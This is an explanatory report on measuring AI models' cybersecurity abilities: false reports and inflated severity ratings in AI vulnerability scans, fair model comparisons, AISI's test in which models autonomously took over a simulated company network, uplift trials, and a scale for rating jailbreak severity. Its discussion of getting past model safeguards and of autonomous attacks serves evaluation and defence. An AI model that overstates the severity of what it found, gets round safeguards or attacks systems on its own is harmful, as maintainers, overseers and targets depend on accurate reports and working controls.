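The evidence should also include the number of attempts. Anthropic ran its system about 1,000 times on the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. It found a 27-year-old flaw that could be used to crash a machine remotely, as well as several dozen other flaws. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues rightly say that this figure only makes sense with hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

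### What false positives cost

A false positive is a report of a vulnerability that does not exist. Suppose a model produces 200 reports, 20 of which describe real flaws, and an expert needs two hours to check each report. Checking them all takes 400 hours, or 20 hours of expert time per real flaw. The checking time per real flaw is the time per report divided by the share of reports that are correct, so if 90% were correct, it would be about 2.2 hours.

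This sum depends heavily on what counts as "real", as two scans of curl show. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the first in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code and sent the curl team a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

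The second scan came from a service that Anthropic launched in October. Projects that sign up receive reports that no human has reviewed, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. In November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
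| Completely wrong | 1 |

At an assumed two hours per report, each confirmed vulnerability would have taken 18 hours. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, which works out to about 2.2 hours per useful report. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The curl team had also recently become stricter about accepting low-severity vulnerabilities, so a few of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. The one completely wrong report was potentially harmful, because its recommended change would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

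Scans also miss flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, found in a community effort after the Mythos scan. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there when Mythos Preview examined it. A program is therefore not proven safe when a strong model finds few flaws in it.

### What Anthropic's counts include

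A count of findings means little unless the reader also knows how many candidates the model produced, how many of them somebody checked, and who judged their severity. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which thousands of raw AI findings became 99 checked reports for six projects, so an announcement could have used either number.

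Anthropic publishes more of these figures than most. It launched its dashboard on May 22, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of the first numbers.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from all Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
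| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Candidates are the weakest evidence that a model found a vulnerability. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 to be real, which gives the dashboard's "true positive" rate of 94.2%.

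That high rate applies to only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic prioritises findings that look serious, so the reviewed group is not a random sample, and the rate among the other 31,590 could be higher or lower. The rate also counts flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix, so it measures how many of the bugs exist, not how many are new or important. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

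Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without independent review by the firms, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives. Some totals on the dashboard fell between October and November because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated one another.

#### Severity

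When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic based its estimate of thousands of serious flaws on a small sample. Experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this rate held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

The May figures, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), were less favourable. Reviewers had by then assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity, so about three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic lowered its projection to nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software from the findings it then had. That number is still large, but it assumes that the reviewed findings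 are typical.

Maintainers appear to rate severity even more strictly. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. But Claude does not always exaggerate severity, as it rated 44 of the 45 findings in curl low and the other medium.

#### The argument over fixes

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results "a staggering failure" because only 217 of the 37,966 findings were marked as fixed. Two months earlier, Garrity (2026) had counted 202 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Trade press articles, such as Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), repeated the figure.

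The figure is too low. Cornelißen, who runs a smaller AI scanning project, compared it with the dashboard and found that 217 is the number of entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 findings with a published fix. Anthropic defines a duplicate as one of its own findings that turned out to be the same bug as another, so the 1,654 entries marked as duplicates don't show that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, as VulnCheck suggested. Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 candidates is also unfair, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

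VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Even with the higher figure, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, but Anthropic acknowledged in May that it was adding work to an already overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that human checking remains the bottleneck.

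Outside counts of CVEs also depend on whom the records credit. A week after the launch, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic. Only 40 credited its researchers, and only one named Glasswing. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, while the dashboard listed 230. VulnCheck searches more widely, and its count includes flaws missing from Anthropic's ledger.

#### What maintainers and partners say

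Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provides some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. According to Anthropic, Mozilla also found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the browser using Mythos Preview. Because the maintainer judged and repaired the flaws, this is much stronger evidence than a list of candidate vulnerabilities.

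Other partners' results are harder to assess. Anthropic said in May that its partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. These organisations know their own code, but they mostly fix flaws privately, and Anthropic did not say how each partner judged severity or how many of the 10,000 flaws they had confirmed.

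Stenberg remains the most detailed public critic. After the May scan he called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing" because he saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than the AI tools curl had already used. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year, which left fewer easy flaws for Mythos Preview to find. He also wrote that AI tools now find security flaws significantly better than any traditional code analyser, and that projects that don't use them are leaving flaws for attackers to find. His experience is good evidence about one program, but curl is unusually well tested, so even a very capable model might find little in it.

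## Comparing one model with another

Stenberg's comparison of Mythos Preview with older AI tools was unequal because the older tools had scanned curl first. Most public comparisons between models are unequal in some way, and whether that matters for a given comparison depends on the claim it is meant to support.

### What has to be equal

Anyone who says that one model can do something another cannot should have given both the same chance to do it. Sometimes that is impossible, for instance because a developer won't let outsiders switch off its model's safeguards. The tester can then report the difference in test conditions and say which model it favours.

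| Condition | How a difference can mislead |
|---|---|
| Task | Finding a flaw, triggering it and exploiting it take different skills |
| Harness | One model may run in software built around its habits, the other in something much cruder |
| Tools | A model that can run code can check its own guesses |
| Hints | A description of the flaw, a patch or a file name may do most of the work |
| Budget | A model that ran out of time, tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) or money might have succeeded with more |
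| Attempts | The best of 16 tries looks better than a single try |
| Elicitation | Testers may have spent weeks learning to prompt one model and an afternoon on the other |
| Model version | One name can cover several versions with different abilities |
| Safeguards | A refusal can look like a lack of skill |

These conditions vary a lot even among well-known tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, draws on about fifteen cyber benchmarks. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of the flaw and has to cause a crash. In OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, the model gets neither a description nor the source code. ExploitBench keeps the target's standard defences on, while ExploitGym turns them off. Most of the benchmarks count a single attempt, but Anthropic allows eight on a test involving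 financial contracts, and OpenAI allows 16 on its simulated networks. A 60% score on one of these tests therefore can't be compared with a 60% score on another.

A perfect score on a benchmark may be impossible because some of its tasks can't be solved. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws allow the kind of exploit the test requires. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, which is 17% of the whole set but about 27% of the flaws that were probably exploitable.

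A comparison can also depend on which version of a model was tested. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview (saved states from different points in its development) on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier checkpoint succeeded three times in ten and the newer one six times. GPT-5.5 also succeeded three times in ten, so it succeeded as often as Mythos Preview or half as often, depending on the checkpoint. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains the public argument over whether Mythos was special, since some people cited results from the earlier version, while Anthropic had given its partners the stronger one.

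Ten attempts per model is also a small sample. If two models both had a true success rate of 45%, they would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

### Success within k tries

The word "can" hides how often a model succeeds. Suppose testers run a model *n* times on a task and it succeeds *c* times. They then want to know how likely it is that at least one of *k* tries would have worked. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* of the *n* runs, and C(*n*−*c*, *k*) of those picks contain only failures. So:

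success within *k* tries = 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Researchers usually write the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds as pass@*k*. Suppose one model finds a flaw in 6 of 10 runs and another finds it in 1 of 10. There are 252 ways to pick five runs out of ten. The weaker model has nine failures, and 126 of the picks contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. The stronger model has only four failures, so any five of its runs include a success, and its pass@5 is 1.0.

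| Tries (*k*) | 6 successes in 10 | 1 success in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both models can find the flaw, and their scores are identical when each gets ten tries. With one try, the stronger model scores six times as high. Anyone can therefore make the two look alike by choosing a large *k*, the number of tries, or different by choosing a small one.

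A model that scores 1.00 at five tries can still fail all five. If its true success rate is 60%, this would happen about 1% of the time. The formula gives the right answer on average over many repeated tests, but an estimate from ten runs can be inaccurate. The more obvious method, putting the observed rate *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives 0.41 for the weaker model at five tries. This method gives too low an answer on average because the curve flattens as *p* rises, so overestimating *p* raises the answer less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

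The fair choice of *k* depends on how easily the user can recognise a success. An attacker can easily tell when an exploit has given them control of a machine, so they can keep running a weak model until something works. If the stronger model costs $20 a run and the weaker one $2, a success costs about $33 on average with the stronger model and $20 with the weaker one. For a maintainer reading vulnerability reports, every failed try is another false report to check, so the success rate on a single try matters much more.

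Some announcements mix average success rates with counts of challenges solved at least once. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models, reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges "at least once". The second figure sounds more impressive, but it counts a challenge the model solved once in many tries the same as one it solved every time.

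### How much the harness changes the result

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (October 2026) measured the effect of the harness using a real web program whose flaws were not yet public. They used an open-source harness that picks out suspicious files by simple pattern matching, prompts a model to investigate them, and then prompts the same model to recheck its findings. Afterwards they merged duplicates, had a model from a different family review new findings, and tried to confirm them with a proof of concept.

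Four models scanned the program twice under each of several conditions. The minimal prompt contained only a request to find vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt added a severity scale, a long list of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. A further condition added a map of the code, showing which functions call which others and where an attacker's input might travel. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per scan.

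| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

GPT-5.5 found 2.6 times as many vulnerabilities as GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt, but only 1.2 times as many with the engineered prompt, where the cheaper Composer-2.5 overtook GPT-5.5. Depending on the prompt, an honest tester could have reported a large or a small gap between the same two models on the same program.

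With the engineered prompt, GLM-5.1 was still worse than GPT-5.5 in some respects. The prompt raised GLM-5.1's cost from about $13 to $71 a scan. The share of its reports that the reviewers rejected or could not confirm rose from 13% to 28%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 10% to 6.5%.

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise that better harnesses help weaker models most. With an engineered prompt and a code map, Gemma found 96% more vulnerabilities than with the minimal prompt, GLM-5.1 found 38% more, Composer-2.5 found 20% more and GPT-5.5 found no more. However, the engineered prompt alone helped GLM-5.1 far more than it helped Gemma, and adding the map made every model except Gemma find fewer vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5, the strongest model with the minimal prompt, gained least both with and without the map. The researchers warn that a model's count with the minimal prompt could shift by a third between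 runs, so only the larger differences are informative.

They also ran 24 pairings of model and harness, twice each, and confirmed 265 distinct vulnerabilities. The best pairing found 160 of them over its two runs, and 38 turned up with only one model. On average, a single run found between 68% and 91% of the vulnerabilities that the same model found in two. If one model reports a flaw that another missed in a single scan, the difference could plausibly be luck. The results also don't rank the models cleanly, because the Claude models ran in Anthropic's own harness, the GPT models in OpenAI's, and many of the others in a very simple one.

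The study did not include Mythos or Fable 5. It shows that a harness can close much of the gap between some models, but not whether one could close the gap with those two.

### When other models reproduce a result

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Critics had already used the same kind of argument against Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview.

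Within two days of the April announcement, Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, tried the showcase flaws on small and cheap models. Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding vulnerabilities. He cut out the one function that contained the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, explained that its input came from the network, and asked eight models to assess its security. Each got a single question and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest models have far more.)

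The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model, GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the full chain of reasoning, and another reconstructed part of it. Qwen3 32B had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well but described the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model, not the model itself.

One objection is that Fort had told the models where to look. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding it in the haystack. Fort acknowledges that some prompts contained hints and that the results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve in an unaided scan, but replies that a good harness narrows the search to small pieces of code anyway. He is partly right, because Anthropic's own harness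 also had separate copies of the model examine one file each. But when a harness splits up a large program, the model sees thousands of harmless pieces for each flawed one, so it also has to recognise safe code.

Fort's original test used only the vulnerable version of the FreeBSD function, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have had a perfect score. After a reader raised the issue, Fort also tested the small models on the repaired function, and most of them failed. Six models assessed each version three times. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

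In a codebase of 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that catches every flaw but raises a false alarm on two thirds of the safe functions would produce about 6,660 false reports. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be much lower, because a newly repaired function looks more suspicious. Even a 1% rate, however, would produce about ten false reports for every real flaw. GPT-OSS-120b did better and was right in all six of its runs. That is promising, but only three of those runs were on safe code, and three correct answers are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

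Fort's evidence on exploits is weaker still. After he described FreeBSD's defences, the models reasoned sensibly about how an attack might work. Mythos Preview had produced a working exploit, but none of the other models proposed the method it used to get around a limit on the size of the attack, and nobody ran the alternatives they suggested.

AISLE has since tried to answer the objection about hand-picked snippets. *System Over Model* describes an AISLE tool that scans whole codebases, and reports that it repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw using models as small as the 3.6-billion-parameter one. This is a much fairer test of discovery, although AISLE knew in advance which flaw it hoped to find, and a scan like this also has to be judged by its false alarms. New flaws are better evidence, and AISLE reports that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed further bugs found with the tool. In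 a separate tally of FreeBSD security advisories from around April, AISLE counted three for itself and three for an Anthropic researcher using Claude. Nobody had told either side where those flaws were. But AISLE's work has used many models, including Anthropic's, so the equal count doesn't show that small models are as good as Mythos Preview.

Replication refutes a claim of uniqueness when another model performs the same task under conditions that are no easier. "Only Mythos Preview can find this flaw" is false if even one other model finds it in the same codebase, without extra hints and without having seen it published. AISI's tests provide a clear example. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 later completed it too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded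 the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

A single success does not refute a claim about how often a model succeeds. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview can both exploit Firefox, but Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181, a difference that would matter to an attacker. To show that one model matches another's success rate, a tester needs many runs on tasks that were not chosen for being easy to reproduce. Announcements tend to feature the most impressive results, and critics may be tempted to replicate the simplest of those.

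Another model's failure to reproduce a result is also weak evidence that only the first model can produce it. The other model may have needed a better harness, a larger budget or more tries, just as GLM-5.1 needed a better prompt.

### Epoch AI's split verdict

Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Mythos Preview in June and gave different answers for exploiting flaws and finding them.

To judge exploit ability, it combined the benchmark scores into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview was therefore very probably ahead of the trend. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because the intervals overlap, but Anthropic's own exploit tests, which compared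 Mythos Preview with older models, are consistent with that lead.

The two models had looked similar on some earlier benchmarks because both scored near the maximum, which left no room for a difference to show. Claims that a new model is "no better" than an old one often have this problem. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and from AISI's simulated networks.

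Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted newly published CVEs of high or critical severity at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

That large rise doesn't show that Mythos Preview finds more flaws for the same effort. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI was funding similar work. Organisations might have produced much the same graph by searching 3.6 times as hard with tools no better than before. Epoch AI also took AISLE's results and the curl scan as signs that earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

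It concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Fort's test on repaired code fits this view, since most small models could not recognise safe code. But outside reviewers often lowered Mythos Preview's severity ratings, so judging severity better than other models does not mean judging it accurately.

A proper test of how well models find flaws would give an older and a newer model the same code, harness and budget, then count the confirmed flaws and false reports. The closest test Epoch AI found was an unpublished Anthropic benchmark, which also measures how well a model exploits the flaws it finds.

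The review lists Mythos 5 at 36.7% on CyScenarioBench as of June, higher than any published score it gives for an earlier model. If Irregular has kept the test the same, GPT-6 Astra has since surpassed it with 59%.

### Safeguards on and off

A test with the safeguards off measures what a model can do, while a test with them on measures what a user can get it to do. The results can differ greatly. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, route exploit development requests to the older Opus 4.8, so anyone who took Fable 5's score with safeguards on as a measure of its ability would conclude that Anthropic had made no progress.

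Here is an invented example with two models and the same set of attack tasks:

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 5% |
| Model Q | 40% | 35% |

Model P is more capable, but Model Q is more useful to an ordinary criminal today. A government deciding how well a developer must protect Model P needs the 80% figure, because an attacker who found a universal jailbreak or stole the model would have roughly that capability. The right-hand column is more useful to a company worried about this month's attacks. Comparing P's 80% with Q's 35% would help neither of them.

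A result with safeguards on also has to include how hard the tester tried to get around them. A 5% success rate on plain requests may rise steeply when someone disguises the requests. A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model has low ability. GPT-6 Astra refuses more of OpenAI's jailbreak tests than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but it is much better at hacking.

The distinction also affects the replication argument, which is that a jailbreak of one model added nothing because another model gives the same help. Anyone making this argument has to test the other model with its public safeguards on. If that model also needs a jailbreak, the help may not be freely available. The exception is a model whose weights anyone can download, because its users can often remove the safeguards.

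### The Zero Energy results

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its hardest test with the safeguards off. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes the test, which used the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network with a deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route, so the models had to find an attack themselves.

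Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives details from the technical report. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login details. It had to gain administrative control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password, and AISI gave it only this goal.

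| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin's headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), used that time, but it was the best of twelve runs and about a third of the median. Thesis9 also rightly objects to some reports' contrast between the five hours and the five months AISI had spent on the network, because it compares passing a test with building it.

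Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had switched off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked recent security patches, from September 2026 onwards.
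- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

Other conditions made the test harder, or at least different. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz notes that AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

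Even so, the results show that both Astra models can reliably take over this network from a starting point inside it, without human help, when nobody is defending it. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, and eleven in eleven imply at least 76%. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. It says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level of the company's risk scale.

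Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so time and cost, rather than success rate, show which is better. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as the other and cost about 40% as much.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also informative, because the same testers used the same network and switched off the safeguards for all three models. It shows a large difference in what the models achieved under AISI's conditions, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol could never do it. AISI says that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have been enough. Longer runs of failures are also stronger evidence. Twelve in a row would put the true success rate below about 22%, but three in a row would only put it below 63%.

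The results don't support the claim that the Astra models can break into a hardened company from the internet, because the router mistake gave the models a foothold. The AI Security Institute (AISI) plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The results also don't show that the models could avoid detection, since nobody was trying to detect them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI says it tightened the safeguards at launch.

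The claim that only OpenAI's models can do this would be even less justified. AISI has not yet published a Zero Energy result for any other developer's model. Mythos 5 might succeed on Zero Energy every time or fail every time, and we can't tell which from its results on The Last Ones or any benchmark.

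## Measuring uplift and rating severity

In AISI's Zero Energy test, the Astra models worked alone, with no human attacker. The results therefore show what the models can do but not their uplift, which is the difference between what an attacker achieves with the model and what the same attacker would achieve with the tools already available. Even a very capable model gives little uplift if something equally good is free to download, and a mediocre one can give a lot to an attacker who has nothing else.

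### Controlled trials

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Testers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task and time limit, but only one group gets the model. The random split matters because people who choose to use AI may also be better hackers.

Suppose 80 people try to break into a practice server. With the model, 12 of 40 succeed, and without it, 5 of 40 do. The success rates are 30% and 12.5%, so the measured uplift is 17.5 percentage points. The standard error, which describes how much that figure would vary if the testers repeated the trial with new volunteers, is:

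√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.125 × 0.875 / 40) ≈ 0.089

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17.5 points, either way, so it runs from roughly 0 to 35 points. The trial is compatible with a model that does nothing and with one that nearly quadruples the success rate. This method is also rough when so few people succeed. Fisher's exact test suits small samples better, and it gives about a one in ten chance of a gap this wide if the model made no difference.

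Somebody reporting the same result could accurately say that the model made people 2.4 times as likely to succeed, but the interval for that ratio runs from about 0.9 to 6.2. If the success rates stayed the same, the testers would have to recruit 320 volunteers, four times as many, to narrow the interval for the uplift to about 9 to 26 points.

The control group's tools matter as much as the sample size. If the group has only a search engine, the trial measures the value of AI in general. If it has another AI model, the trial measures what the tested model adds beyond the other one. A trial of Fable 5 against a search engine could find a large uplift even if GPT-5.5 gave the same help.

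Comparing models with each other is cheaper than recruiting people, but the tester must infer the uplift. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. They trained it further to do as well as possible in capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers solve puzzles to reach a hidden piece of text. The further-trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level for cyber capability. They also compared it with other downloadable models, which is closer to an attacker's real choice because o3 came with OpenAI's safeguards and a downloaded model need not have any.

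Anecdotes usually lack a control group. In one, Anthropic engineers with no security training used Mythos Preview and woke up to a working exploit, but the story has no comparable group using an older model. It is good evidence that Mythos Preview can help beginners, but it doesn't show how much more it helps them than an older model would.

### Novices and experts

An average can hide who benefits. Suppose half the volunteers in each group of the invented trial were novices and half were security experts:

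| | With the model | Without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 25 points |
| Experts | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 10 points |

Uplift for novices mainly increases the number of people who can carry out an attack. Uplift for experts can make new attacks possible, because experts already work at the limit of what anyone can do. A government worried about petty crime would therefore focus on the novice figures in the table, and one worried about sabotage of a power grid would focus on the expert figures. Splitting the sample also makes each figure less certain. The interval for experts runs from about −18 to 38 points, so this trial provides almost no evidence about the effect on them.

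Success rates can miss uplift for experts. If nearly every expert finishes the task with or without the model, the measured uplift is close to zero even if the model cuts the work from four days to two. An attacker who works twice as fast can attack twice as many targets, so a trial with experts should record time as well as success.

Novices don't always gain more, either, because they may be unable to tell which of a model's suspected flaws are real.

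### What counts as "material"

Developers' safety policies depend on judgements about uplift. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the policies set capability thresholds, and a developer has to add safeguards if a model reaches a threshold and could otherwise enable serious harm. But the thresholds often use phrases such as "material uplift" without giving a number.

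A policy that used only the word "material" would allow one developer to call the invented trial's result material because success more than doubled, and another to call it immaterial because 70% of the people with the model still failed.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the companies' updated frameworks for having "weak teeth" and sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, but it is right that quantitative thresholds are sometimes missing.

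Developers reasonably reply that no single threshold would work for every task. A gain of 15 points is impossible to reach on a task that 95% of the control group can already do, while a gain of 3 points might be alarming if the task is taking over a power station. The Forum calls thresholds for cyber risks challenging to set and evaluate. Developers could still publish each threshold together with the test it applies to. The number might be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could see when a model crossed it and when the developer moved it.

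### Risk models built on benchmarks

Trials with people are slow, and developers release new AI models every few months. Nine cyber risk models from December 2025 are a quicker way to estimate uplift. Each one breaks a type of attack into parts and calculates uplift from an AI model's benchmark scores, using experts' estimates of how much a given score would change each part.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, might look like this:

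| | Without AI | With AI, by the experts' best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Loss per successful attack | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $2.9 million |

No single row looks alarming, but together the changes multiply to about 2.9 (1.3 × 1.5 × 1.5). A trial that measured only the chance of success would have missed most of the increase. The breakdown also lets people dispute a particular row instead of arguing about whether AI is dangerous.

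The main weakness is in estimating the success of real attacks from a benchmark score. A benchmark can show that a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles, but experts still have to guess how much this changes a ransomware gang's success rate against companies that are also improving their defences. In this example, if their estimates for the chance of success ranged from 2% to 5%, the expected loss would range from $1.95 million to $4.9 million. Because most of the dollar figure is opinion, this kind of risk model is useful for finding out which assumptions matter but is poor evidence that a particular AI system has crossed a threshold.

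### The CJS scale

Developers have to judge a jailbreak even faster, because they must decide within days or hours how urgently to respond. Anthropic outlined a severity scale when Fable 5 returned and published a fuller draft within days. It said a shared standard would help developers decide which findings to deal with first and describe risks to governments consistently. Its partners included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report had started the dispute.

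The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a big time saving for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Help that existing tools already give, or output that an expert has to sort through |
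| Breadth | One technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | The technique works on only a single vulnerability, which scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work, and the user needs little skill with AI | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | The technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

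Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a security expert or only a novice, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak could rate high on the first and low on the second if its output would help a security expert but only someone skilled at jailbreaking could get it to work.

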